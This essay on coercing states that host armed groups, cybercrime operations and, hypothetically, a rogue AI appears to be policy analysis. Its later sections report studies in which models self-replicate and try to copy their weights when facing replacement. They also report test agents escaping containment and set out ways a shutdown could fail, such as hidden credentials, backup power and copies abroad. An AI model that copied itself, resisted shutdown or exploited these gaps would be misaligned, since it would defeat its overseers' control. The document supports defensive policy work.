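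Turkey's parliament voted 468 to 88 in August to let lower-ranking PKK members come home if they had taken no part in killings or other serious crimes (Xinhua, *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament*, 2026). The law takes effect in practice only after the security agencies find that the PKK has given up all its weapons and the National Security Council confirms it (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament*, 2026). The council met on 26 November but did not confirm that the PKK had disarmed (Bianet, *MGK "teyit, tespit" yapmadı, bildiri her zamanki gibi*).

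According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, about 4,500 members could return under the law, but between 300 and 800 leaders could not. Öcalan could not find a country that would accept him in 1998, and if these leaders cannot find one either, they will have a reason to stay armed in the mountains.

### What Turkey owes to the expulsion

The expulsion led directly to Öcalan's capture, because Turkish agents could hardly have seized him in Damascus while Syrian intelligence protected him. The capture brought the PKK's ceasefire and withdrawal to Iraq. The expulsion also led to twelve years in which Syria gave the group no help.

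Deaths also seem to have fallen after the expulsion. The war killed more than 30,000 people between 1984 and 1998, and the usual estimate for the whole conflict is about 40,000. That would be over 2,000 deaths a year before the expulsion and fewer than 400 a year in the 27 years after it. But the totals are round numbers, and Turkey was already winning on the battlefield before October 1998, so some of the decline would have happened anyway.

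It is much harder to credit the expulsion with the PKK's dissolution in 2025. Öcalan could call for it from a Turkish prison only because Turkey had caught him, and fighters still listened to him. But he had been in prison for 26 years by then, and the PKK had fought for most of that time. The Turkish campaign in Iraq, Assad's fall and Bahçeli's offer were all more recent. The expulsion was probably necessary for the war to end the way it seems to be ending, but it didn't cause the war to end.

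### The PLO moves closer, then further away

Jordan kept its border with Israel closed to the PLO after July 1971. Hussein had his own reasons to do so, and he and the PLO remained rivals for two decades, chiefly over who should speak for the Palestinians of the West Bank, according to the Center for Israel Education. Israel gained a quiet eastern border, its longest.

But the expulsion also led members of Fatah to form a group to take revenge, the Black September Organization, named after the month of Hussein's attack. They murdered Jordan's prime minister and took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics in September 1972, where 11 athletes and coaches died. Fatah let the group lapse within a couple of years, as Arafat sought recognition from foreign governments and such attacks became an embarrassment.

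The greater danger to Israel came from the PLO's new base in Lebanon, where the government had already accepted its presence and the army could not throw it out. In April and May 1974, gunmen from two Palestinian groups who had come from Lebanon killed 18 people in Kiryat Shmona and more than 20 schoolchildren at Ma'alot. By 1982 the PLO had artillery, rockets and some tanks, and ran its own hospitals and workshops. Israel had become safer along the Jordan River but less safe in Galilee. That year, eleven years after the PLO left Jordan, Israel went to war to force it out of Lebanon.

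Arafat settled in Tunis in 1982, about 2,300 kilometres from Israel. The PLO could no longer shell Israeli towns or send raiders across the border on foot, and its fighters were scattered over eight countries. Israel still attacked it in Tunis, bombing its headquarters in October 1985, which killed about 60 people, and sending commandos who killed Arafat's deputy Khalil al-Wazir at his home in April 1988. Some fighters slipped back into the refugee camps in Lebanon. From 1985 the Amal movement, with Syrian support, besieged those camps for much of three years to stop the PLO from rebuilding there.

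The PLO began turning to diplomacy before it lost Lebanon in 1982, although many accounts treat that loss as the reason. In 1974 its parliament agreed to set up a Palestinian authority on any part of the land it could get, and Arafat addressed the UN General Assembly. After 1982 the PLO had few options besides diplomacy. Even then, it took six more years and an uprising in the occupied territories, which began in December 1987 and which the PLO had not planned, before Arafat renounced terrorism and accepted the UN resolution that was to be the basis for peace talks. The PLO then lost its Gulf funding by siding with Iraq in 1990. It recognised Israel in 1993, and Arafat moved to Gaza the next year.

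Losing its front line with Israel probably made the PLO more willing to negotiate. The Israeli government of 1982 had hoped for the opposite. It expected the defeat to weaken the PLO's hold on the West Bank and let Israel keep the territory. Israel also still faced a threat from southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah soon replaced the PLO.

### What Afghanistan gave bin Laden

Bin Laden, already short of money, lost most of what he had invested in Sudan when he was expelled. The 9/11 Commission judged that he left significantly weakened. If he had gone to a country whose government watched him closely, the expulsion might have counted as a success for coercion.

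Afghanistan suited Osama bin Laden much better than Sudan had. According to the 9/11 Commission, al-Qaeda's members could enter and leave the country without visas, import weapons, and drive cars with defence ministry number plates. The commission cited American intelligence estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 men trained in camps he supported there between 1996 and September 2001. In return, al-Qaeda paid the Taliban an estimated $20 million a year, so the Taliban depended partly on the group they sheltered. Three of the four hijackers who flew the planes on September 11 were students from Hamburg who went to Afghanistan in late 1999, and al-Qaeda picked them for the plot there.

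Some of the harm did not result from the move. While bin Laden was still in Sudan, al-Qaeda set up the Nairobi cell that bombed the American embassy in 1998. Al-Qaeda might well have attacked Americans from Sudan too. But American pressure had moved him to a host that the United States could not influence. The Taliban had few foreign ties to lose, whereas Sudan's government had already given way to outside pressure once.

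### When displacement does harm

| Departure | Where the group went | Leader | Old host's promise | Was the coercer safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLO from Jordan, 1971 | A weak host on Israel's border | Free | Jordan allowed no new bases for raids | In the east, but not in the north |
| PLO from Beirut, 1982 | Tunis and seven other countries | Free | Lebanon could not guarantee anything | From the PLO, yes; Hezbollah replaced it |
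| Bin Laden from Sudan, 1996 | A host that welcomed him | Free | Sudan did not take him back | No |
| PKK from Syria, 1998 | Mountains in Iraq beyond any government's control | Caught in 129 days | Syria kept it for about 12 years | Yes, at first; less so after 2004 |

Four departures are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but they do show that moving a group further away doesn't always protect the coercer. Distance protected Israel from the PLO because the PLO fought by crossing borders and shelling towns, but it didn't protect against al-Qaeda, whose men travelled on ordinary airliners. A coercer has to know how a group attacks before it can tell whether driving it further away will help.

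Even when the old host kept its word, the coercing state did not always become much safer. Jordan took in some of the PLO's fighters from Beirut in 1982 and let the organisation keep offices in Amman until 1986, but it did not let the PLO use the country as a base for raids again. Sudan did not take bin Laden back. Israel and the United States still gained little safety overall, because in each case the next host was worse. Turkey benefited more from Syria's good faith because the PKK was already using its other refuge, so losing Syria left it with fewer ways into Turkey.

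The next host's attitude explains more of what happened to the groups. Lebanon could not restrain the PLO and the Taliban did not want to restrain al-Qaeda, and both groups grew stronger after they moved. Tunisia took in the PLO's leaders but has no border with Israel. Öcalan, the PKK's founder, had no next host and was captured after four months. Capturing a leader may also help only if his followers obey him. The PKK stopped fighting when Öcalan ordered it to from prison, but a looser movement might have replaced him and fought on.

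Coercers rarely choose where an expelled group goes. The United States tried to in 1982, when it spread the PLO's fighters across several countries. The PLO never again concentrated an army outside the Palestinian territories. When Sudan expelled bin Laden in 1996, nobody arranged for him to go somewhere he would be closely watched.

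## Have states been made to shut down criminal servers and online fraud centres?

Online criminals can move their data in hours and their staff in days, while an expelled armed group has to find a country that will take its people, so a government that presses the criminals' hosts has even more reason to worry that they will move elsewhere. No government is known to have pressed another over computers running a rogue AI. The nearest precedents are campaigns against ransomware gangs in Russia, against companies that rent servers to such gangs, and against the fraud compounds of Myanmar and Cambodia. In all of them, the harm travels over a network, the police who could stop it at the source answer to another government, and the operators need electricity, machines and local protection.

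### Russia and the REvil arrests

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 one gang's attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast. REvil, another gang, attacked the meat company JBS that month and the software firm Kaseya in July. Many of the gangs' members lived in Russia, which had long left such hackers alone if they spared Russian victims.

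At their Geneva summit on 16 June 2021, President Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors, such as energy and water, that were off limits to attack, and hinted that Russian pipelines were vulnerable too. After the Kaseya attack, he called Putin on 9 July and said he expected Russia to act against criminals on its soil even when the state was not behind them. According to the journalist Joe Warminsky, the United States also gave Russia the names of hackers.

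For six months Russia took no visible action. On 14 January 2022 the FSB, its domestic intelligence service, searched 25 addresses and detained 14 people, according to Reuters' *Russia takes down REvil hacking group at U.S. request* (2022). The FSB said it had acted on an American request and had eliminated REvil (Interfax, *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*). American officials believed one of the detained men was behind the pipeline attack, according to DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022).

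American pressure explains why the FSB targeted REvil, but not why it acted when it did. Biden's warnings were seven months old, while Russia had just massed 100,000 troops on Ukraine's border. Krebs on Security (2022), a website that covers cybercrime, reported that many experts saw the arrests as an effort to reduce that tension. Russia also lost little by giving up REvil, because the gang was already close to finished. American and European authorities had announced arrests and indictments against it on 8 November 2021, according to National Law Review's *Russian Federal Security Service Reportedly Detains Members of REvil Ransomware Group* (2022), and its sites had already gone offline.

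The United States had few ways to check what followed. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, and the men faced at most seven years in prison, according to Meduza's *Russian FSB busts ransomware group REvil at U.S. request* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and in April a Russian security official said that Washington had closed the two governments' channel on cybersecurity. Russian courts convicted eight of the men of offences involving stolen payment cards and malware, but did not try them for the attacks on American companies. Four received between four and a half and six years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 and were released because they had already served the time.

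The arrests were therefore real, and the men lost more than three years of their lives, but the ransomware business did not shrink for long. Other gangs took REvil's place, and Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransom payments worldwide fell in 2022 but passed a billion dollars in 2023.

### Hosting companies that ignore complaints

Ransomware gangs usually rent their servers. Ordinary hosting companies will disconnect a customer after a police complaint, but "bulletproof" hosts advertise that they won't. The National Crime Agency (2025), Britain's police force for organised crime, calls bulletproof hosts a digital "safe haven".

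In 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on several Russian providers. They sanctioned Zservers on 11 February, accusing it of supplying LockBit, a gang that had taken more than $120 million from thousands of victims, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The next day Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in an Amsterdam data centre, according to The Record's *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers*. Although the company was Russian, those servers were in the Netherlands, where the police were willing to act, so no coercion was needed to shut them down.

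Aeza, based in St Petersburg, was harder to reach. When the United States sanctioned it on 1 July, Russian police had already arrested two of its owners. The arrests were for hosting BlackSprut, an online drug market for Russian buyers, and not for the software that Aeza's customers used to steal from Americans (US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*). Russia could act against the company, but it did so over harm to itself, much as Pakistan's army fought the militants who were attacking Pakistan.

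Aeza kept operating under its remaining owner and found a new name. Silent Push, a security company, saw Aeza's internet addresses start moving to a British company called Hypercore within about three weeks of the sanctions. On 19 November, over four months after those sanctions, the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, along with Aeza's new director and sister companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same day, the two countries and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another St Petersburg provider, and three of its leaders (Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025)). There is less public evidence about whether Zservers or Media Land came back.

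By 2026 Virtualine, a Russian-speaking hosting company, was selling an "additional protection plan" under which, if police made a request about a customer's server, it would move the server to another shell company and switch it back on, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). American authorities seized its main web address on 27 October. Dutch police took dozens of its servers from a data centre in Limburg, which knocked hundreds of virtual servers offline, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers (Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*).

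Virtualine was back on a second web address within hours of the FBI seizure. But Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) also reported that very little of the internet was still carrying traffic to Virtualine's network, usually a sign that an operator is in serious trouble. Losing the machines and the customer list probably hurt the company much more than losing the web address, because customers had paid for secrecy.

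Outsiders could track these moves, which nobody could do with the PKK's. Every large network on the internet has a registered number, and other networks publish which addresses they reach through it. Silent Push had spotted Virtualine's network in February, when addresses began moving there from a known bulletproof provider. Payments can also be traced. The tracing firm TRM Labs calculated that Virtualine received close to a fifth of the criminal money flowing to the bulletproof providers it tracked in 2026, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). This monitoring shows where a service is and who pays for it, but it cannot show what the machines are doing or find a service that has stopped using a network under investigation.

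As far as the public record shows, the sanctions did not make Russia do anything. They targeted the companies and anyone who traded with them, and Russia faced no direct penalty for letting the companies stay.

### The compounds of Myanmar

Online fraud in South-East Asia needs workers as well as servers. Its compounds hold thousands of them, many trafficked, who persuade strangers abroad to invest in fake schemes or gamble on rigged sites. The size of the compounds makes them visible and ties them to local suppliers. In Myanmar, their host is usually a militia rather than the government.

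China had the first large success, on its own border. In 2023 it pressed Myanmar's military rulers to close the compounds in the Kokang region, which a militia allied with the army controlled, with little result. That October, rebel groups attacked the region and promised to destroy the compounds, and most analysts think China let them. The militia lost the regional capital in January 2024, and by the end of that month Myanmar had handed China more than 40,000 fraud suspects. As in Lesotho in 1986, the demand succeeded after a change in who held power.

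Further south, the compounds around Myawaddy got their electricity, fuel and internet from Thailand. In late January 2025 Liu Zhongyi, a Chinese assistant minister, urged Thailand to do more, according to The Record's *Thailand cuts power supply to Myanmar scam hubs*. On 5 February Thailand cut off all three supplies to five border areas, hours before its prime minister left for an official visit to Beijing (Fortune (2025)). China was coercing Thailand, or at least pressing it, in order to put pressure on Myanmar. A Thai security source told The Nation that the aim of the cuts was to force Myanmar to act (*Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* (2025)).

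The cut reduced electricity use in Shwe Kokko, one of the main compound towns, by 40 per cent within days, and by the end of February the militias had released about 7,000 workers. The effect then faded. Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) reported that lights had stayed on in at least one town from the first day, apparently on generators. The compounds also replaced the Thai lines with satellite internet receivers. SpaceX said in October 2025 that it had disabled more than 2,500 of its Starlink receivers near suspected compounds. Ordinary residents had fewer alternatives. The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025) reported that households and hospitals in Myawaddy were in turmoil within a day, and Frontier Myanmar found that the fuel ban hurt local people most.

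Under Chinese pressure, Myanmar's army began moving against online fraud centres in Myawaddy in October 2025 and demolished more than 630 buildings. Satellite images show that Thitkate, a nearby site, was bare ground in June 2026 and had a cluster of buildings by August, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *緬甸電詐園區死灰復燃 發9300多則招聘訊息*. When the army announced that it had demolished 56 high-rises in Shwe Kokko, a resident said that they had long stood empty and that the soldiers had avoided the active ones (Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings*).

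In September 2026 a militia formerly allied with the army was hiring vehicles and sending armed escorts every day to move operators from Shwe Kokko to new sites, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*. Other gangs had begun moving in mid-July to Payathonzu, one of the areas that Thailand had cut off, after the army warned the militia sheltering them (Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure*). Warning a host before a raid gives it time to comply, as Biddle says a threat must, but here it also gave the gangs time to leave.

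Some raids were real. On 21 October 2026 the authorities arrested 99 Chinese suspects and seized two Starlink receivers near Mong Hsat, where gangs had fled from the border town of Tachileik (Chiang Rai Times, *Myanmar Military Takes Down Chinese Scam Call Center*). Ten days later police found 83 Thais working on two floors of a hotel in Tachileik (The Thaiger, *Myanmar police arrest 83 Thais in border hotel scam raid*).

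### Cambodia and the Prince Group

Cambodia's government controls its territory, so it could not claim to be too weak to act. Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born founder of the Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates, had advised two of the country's prime ministers. On 14 October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned him and his network. American prosecutors also charged him with fraud and sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin.

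Cambodia arrested him less than three months later and sent him to China on 7 January 2026. Two associates followed on 1 April and 17 June, according to *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Zhang (2026) reports in *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* that Chinese police accused the second associate, Liu Ren, of running gambling sites that aggressively solicited Chinese citizens.

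It is hard to divide the credit between Washington and Beijing. Cambodia dates its campaign against the compounds from July 2025, so the October sanctions did not start it. But Chen had been safe until then, and the sanctions made him a danger to any bank that dealt with him. In a November 2026 briefing on its response to the American sanctions, the government said it had revoked 18 casino licences in his network (The Straits Times' *Cambodia revokes 18 Prince-linked casino licences as scam crackdown rolls on*). British sanctions may have worked the same way against Eang Soklim, the director of a compound for up to 20,000 people. Britain sanctioned him in March 2026, and by October Cambodia said it had arrested him and five other alleged ringleaders. The sanctions probably made these men not worth protecting, while China's influence decided where Chen went. A trial in China may also have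 suited Cambodian officials better than an American one, where he could have testified in public about who had helped him.

Cambodia says that between July 2025 and October 2026 it took action at 972 locations, charged and detained 5,032 suspects, and sent home 23,760 foreigners. In August the minister in charge, Chhay Sinarith, said that the big compounds were gone. Cambodia has not published a full list of the sites it raided, and John Wojcik, an analyst at TRM Labs, said that many large compounds were still active while other operators had scattered to smaller sites (The Straits Times' *Cambodia to target scam ‘masterminds’ as critics question crackdown’s effectiveness*). The government says that at least 29 suspects in the Prince Group case have fled abroad (The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia’s Prince Group assets frozen*).

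In September Cambodia showed 78 journalists around Eang Soklim's compound, No. 8 Park. The visit proved that one site had closed. Payment records were a better check. The tracing firm Elliptic found that ten merchants inside the compound received about $393,000 in January 2026, half a year into the campaign (The Standard's *Cambodia opens 'No. 8 Park' scam compound to media*). Neither method can show how many people work from guesthouses, homes and cafés, where some of the gangs have gone.

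The operators have also been changing whom they defraud. Gangs that first targeted people in China have turned to Spain and Latin America in the past year, according to ABC Color's *Camboya congela activos de casi 1.000 millones de dólares* (2026). About 84 per cent of some 9,300 recruitment adverts for compounds around Myawaddy specified American victims (NOWnews' *緬甸KK園區拆了還沒完！*). China has had more influence than any other coercer over the hosts of these compounds. If its own citizens are losing less, it has less reason to use that influence, so the gangs can become somewhat safer without moving.

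## What would work on a state that hosts a rogue AI's computers?

A rogue AI, as the term is used here, is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes, keeps itself running and can no longer be shut down by them. Criminal hosting companies can move a customer's server within hours, but people have to do the work, and police sometimes catch them. A rogue AI would move itself, but it would still need chips, data centres and electricity, and every chip is in some country. That country would be its host state, whether or not the government knew, and other governments might press it to switch the machines off. Any judgement about what would work has to combine recent evidence about AI with reasoning from the older cases.

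### Rented, stolen or provided machines

An AI model is mainly a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, while others publish theirs as "open-weight" models. A rogue system would need a copy of a capable model's weights on machines that its operators don't control, and it could get those machines in three ways.

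A rogue AI could rent its computers. According to *on the loose*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, one group of researchers thinks a "self-sovereign" AI would need to decide for itself what to do, pay for its own computing, move its weights between providers, and adapt when conditions changed. It might earn the money by selling services to people. The provider would see a paying customer, and the host government would probably not notice. Some networks also pool computers from many owners so that no single owner can stop a program. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes an accountability gap on such networks, because the designers, the machine owners, the people who set the network's rules and those who pay for it each carry only part of the responsibility.

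A rogue AI could also steal computing power. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that uses an AI model to break into computers and then runs the model on their chips. The owners of those computers would be victims, probably in many countries.

Finally, a government could provide the machines. States and criminal groups have strong reasons to build AI agents that can carry out long cyber operations without supervision. A government that lost control of such an agent might leave it running as long as it was mostly hurting an enemy.

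These routes fit the four kinds of host described at the start fairly well, though this is an inference that no actual case supports yet.

| Kind of host | How the AI would come to run there | What the government would lose by shutting it down | What might move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The state provides the machines | A weapon or a source of income | A threat or inducement worth more than the AI |
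| Passive | Local companies rent to it and officials look away | Some revenue and the companies' goodwill | A penalty for looking away |
| Unable | It runs on stolen capacity in many private computers | Very little | Technical help |
| Unaware | It rents under a false name | Very little | Evidence |

At least at first, the most common hosts of a rogue AI would probably be governments that don't know it is on their territory, because a server rented by an AI looks like any other. Such governments are probably the rarest hosts of armed groups. Threatening an unaware government before telling it what it hosts would waste time and make it suspicious.

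### How real the possibility is at the end of 2026

In 2024 METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, described the danger of "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources for themselves and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey from August 2025, found that models could already do many of the steps involved. But the best model it discussed managed only software tasks that would take a person about two hours, and the survey put the threshold for replication at tasks lasting weeks.

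Models have improved quickly since then. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The Claude models couldn't access their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model. Open-weight models copied themselves, and the best succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, an open-weight model copied itself from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and then to India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention.

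The researchers made the tests easier by giving every target a simple weakness and no defences, and by telling the models what to do. They measured whether a model can replicate, not whether it would try. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure, and another in which some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that their developers would replace them. They also cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which saw success rates on its replication tests rise from 5 to 60 per cent but no spontaneous attempts.

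A rogue AI might not need a data centre. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The AI That Refuses to Die* reports that Anthropic's researchers ran a medium-sized model split across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, so a page of text would take about half an hour. In a second experiment, a larger model installed AI software on all eight devices of a simplified test network in four out of five trials. The researchers have not shown a small model spreading by itself through ordinary household devices, but they thought small models might be able to by the end of 2026.

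Outside the laboratory, the event closest to a rogue AI is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports an estimate by METR and Redwood Research that about 700 agents got out between 11 and 13 July and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. No government or person had ordered the attack. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The agents meet only the first part of the definition of a rogue AI, acting against their operators' wishes. The published accounts describe them as trying to do well in the test and don't mention copies surviving elsewhere, and OpenAI could still stop them once it knew. In a report for CNAS, a Washington think tank,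 Ben Hayum writes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed that summer that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests.

In October 2026 a research group called Swarmchasers found stray AI agents on a Tencent cloud platform in China. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that the agents were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. The agents had tried to get around a map service's protections against bots, but the researchers found no evidence that they had got into private systems. Tencent confirmed that the agents came from evaluations of other developers' models. On the same day the Chinese government released draft export controls that also cover agents able to plan and coordinate on their own. The published evidence was enough to get an answer from Tencent within about a week, and Mint mentions no foreign pressure.

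No public evidence shows a government knowingly sheltering a rogue AI. A government that did so would have good reason to deny it, as Syria denied sheltering Öcalan, but no government has been publicly accused of it either. The July incident suggests that the first rogue AI would be more likely to escape from a company than to be sheltered by a government.

### What a coercer could use

Most countries import the chips that run advanced AI, so the countries that design and make them have some leverage over a host state before any crisis begins. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat advanced chips rather like nuclear fissile material. They recommend that governments track the location and stocks of chips, stop smuggling, and use chips that can report their own location. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories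 compare an importing country to an air force flying foreign aircraft, whose supplier can cut it off, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026).

Chip controls work slowly, however, because the chips a host already has keep running. They are also much more useful for finding large sites than small ones. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, and nobody could hide it. The open-weight model that copied itself through four countries ran on one processor, in a card released in 2020, so location checks built into new chips would not find it. In September 2026 Nvidia launched a tool that monitors agents at the hardware level and quarantines those that stray, but a host has to install it first.

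Cloud companies and network operators can act much faster than chip suppliers. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, set out the steps open to American authorities and the reason each might fail:

1. Detect the system. It may hide what it is doing.
2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials. It may hold accounts that nobody knows about.
3. Have the developer shut the model down. Copies may be running where the developer has no control.
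4. Have the data centre's operator shut the site. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
5. Force network companies to cut the site off. One missed connection is enough to defeat this.
6. Cut the electricity. Backup power may keep the site going, or the AI may use computers abroad.

One analysis concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue AI's power quickly today, and that going through the courts is the realistic option. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. These methods may also fail together, because a capable system could deceive or threaten the people who would order the shutdown.

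The study covers only the United States, but it affects how a coercer should judge other governments' claims of weakness. If the country with the most AI companies couldn't manage a fast shutdown at home, a foreign government that says it can't either may well be telling the truth, even though such claims often deserve suspicion.

Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on the third step. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them. That would help with a system on the developer's own machines but not with a copy in another country. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes Jason Rebholz, the head of a security company, who thinks a universal switch is nearly impossible today and likens it to shutting down the internet globally. Axios' *The scramble to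 build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that strong AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down by unplugging one machine. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that nobody has settled who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, reports that the British government rejected a similar amendment partly because blocking models at home would not stop them elsewhere.

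American companies also own many data centres abroad, and Washington could order them to disconnect a customer without asking the host government. But each use of this power may leave Washington with less influence the next time. After the US government blocked access to Fable, one of Anthropic's models, the main reaction in other countries was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch" over AI, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. The alarm strengthened the case for building national systems that no foreign supplier can turn off.

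Sanctions could work against an AI that rents its machines, because somebody has to receive the payments. Investigators already trace money that flows to criminal hosting companies. A government whose providers took payments from a rogue AI could be put on something like the FATF's grey list, with published duties such as checking who rents large amounts of computing and answering abuse reports promptly. This extrapolates from Pakistan, where grey-listing got results but took more than four years. The method would suit passive hosts and long-term prevention, but it would be too slow for an emergency and would not affect an AI running on stolen capacity, which pays nobody.

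A treaty could settle in advance what each government must do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an example drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. The draft includes verification because the parties don't trust each other.

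Restrictions on training come too late once a dangerous system exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes that governance would then have to focus on inference, which means running a finished model. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so inspectors would have many more sites to find. Even so, governments that had already counted their chips and admitted inspectors to their largest sites would have a much better chance of finding a rogue system than governments starting from nothing.

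Threats of force are the closest equivalent to what Turkey did in 1998. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. Fear of this sabotage should keep every state from trying. These threats are meant to deter large training projects, which are hard to move. Against a host already running a rogue system, the same threats would have to compel it to act, with all the extra difficulties that Sechser lists.

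Data centres can be attacked. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta 2026) calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure, and notes that the sites served clients on all sides. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. Bombing a data centre would stop the copies of the AI running there, but it would also cut off computing for the hospitals, banks and shops that used the same building, and it would not affect copies elsewhere.

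In late 2025, Vermeer, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, studied three options against a system that had already spread around the world. He chose ones that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach: setting off nuclear weapons high above the earth to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, or releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system. All three have an uncertain chance of success and could do great damage to bystanders. They are also brute force rather than coercion, and they would be hard to believe as threats because each would hurt the coercer and its allies along with the host, and the first might look like the start of a nuclear war.

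In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), instead want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and avoid strategic disasters, without trying to restrict the pace of AI progress. Better-defended computers would also deny a rogue AI computing capacity it could otherwise steal, and they wouldn't require any foreign government's agreement, but they wouldn't shut the AI down.

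### Testing the comparison with armed groups

No data can yet show whether a state hosting a rogue AI would behave like one hosting an armed group. The comparison rests on reasoning from the earlier cases, and some of it favours the coercer.

A large data centre has a fixed, known address, and a site of several hundred megawatts is visible to its power company, its neighbours and satellites. It also depends on imported chips and spare parts. Its staff don't carry weapons, so a government that ordered it closed would risk lawsuits and lost business, whereas Hussein risked his throne and Lebanon's leaders risked splitting their army. The host's domestic loss from acting, D in the earlier inequality, would therefore usually be small.

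Copies of the model, however, can leave much faster than fighters. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes and would take a little over seven minutes to transfer over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second. In the demonstration by Air and colleagues, each move took 54 minutes on average, including the break-in and the installation. Öcalan needed two or three days to leave Damascus after his hosts told him to go. Even a one-day deadline might give copies time to leave, as the army's warning did for Myanmar's fraud gangs. The request would have to be secret and the shutdown almost immediate, which leaves little room for bargaining, mediators or saving face.

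Many hosts would also have to act at about the same time. If 20 governments each had a 90 per cent chance of shutting down the AI's copies on their territory, and decided independently, the chance that all 20 would do it would be about 12 per cent. In 1982, American diplomats spent weeks finding the eight countries needed to take the PLO's fighters.

If one host refused to cooperate, other governments' efforts would still be useful. Suppose, as an invented example, that each copy of the AI produces one new copy every ten days, and that cooperative governments find and remove a copy after two days on average. Each copy in their territory then leaves an average of 0.2 successors, so the population there dies out. Now suppose that one host refuses and shelters a steady 100 copies, whose offspring all go abroad. Ten new copies then reach the cooperative countries each day. Each leads to 1.25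 copies in all, counting itself and its successors, and each copy lasts two days, so about 25 copies would be running there at any time. Those countries would never be rid of the problem, but it would stay small as long as they kept looking. If they took more than ten days on average to find a copy, each copy would leave more than one successor, and the number would grow even without new copies from the host that refused.

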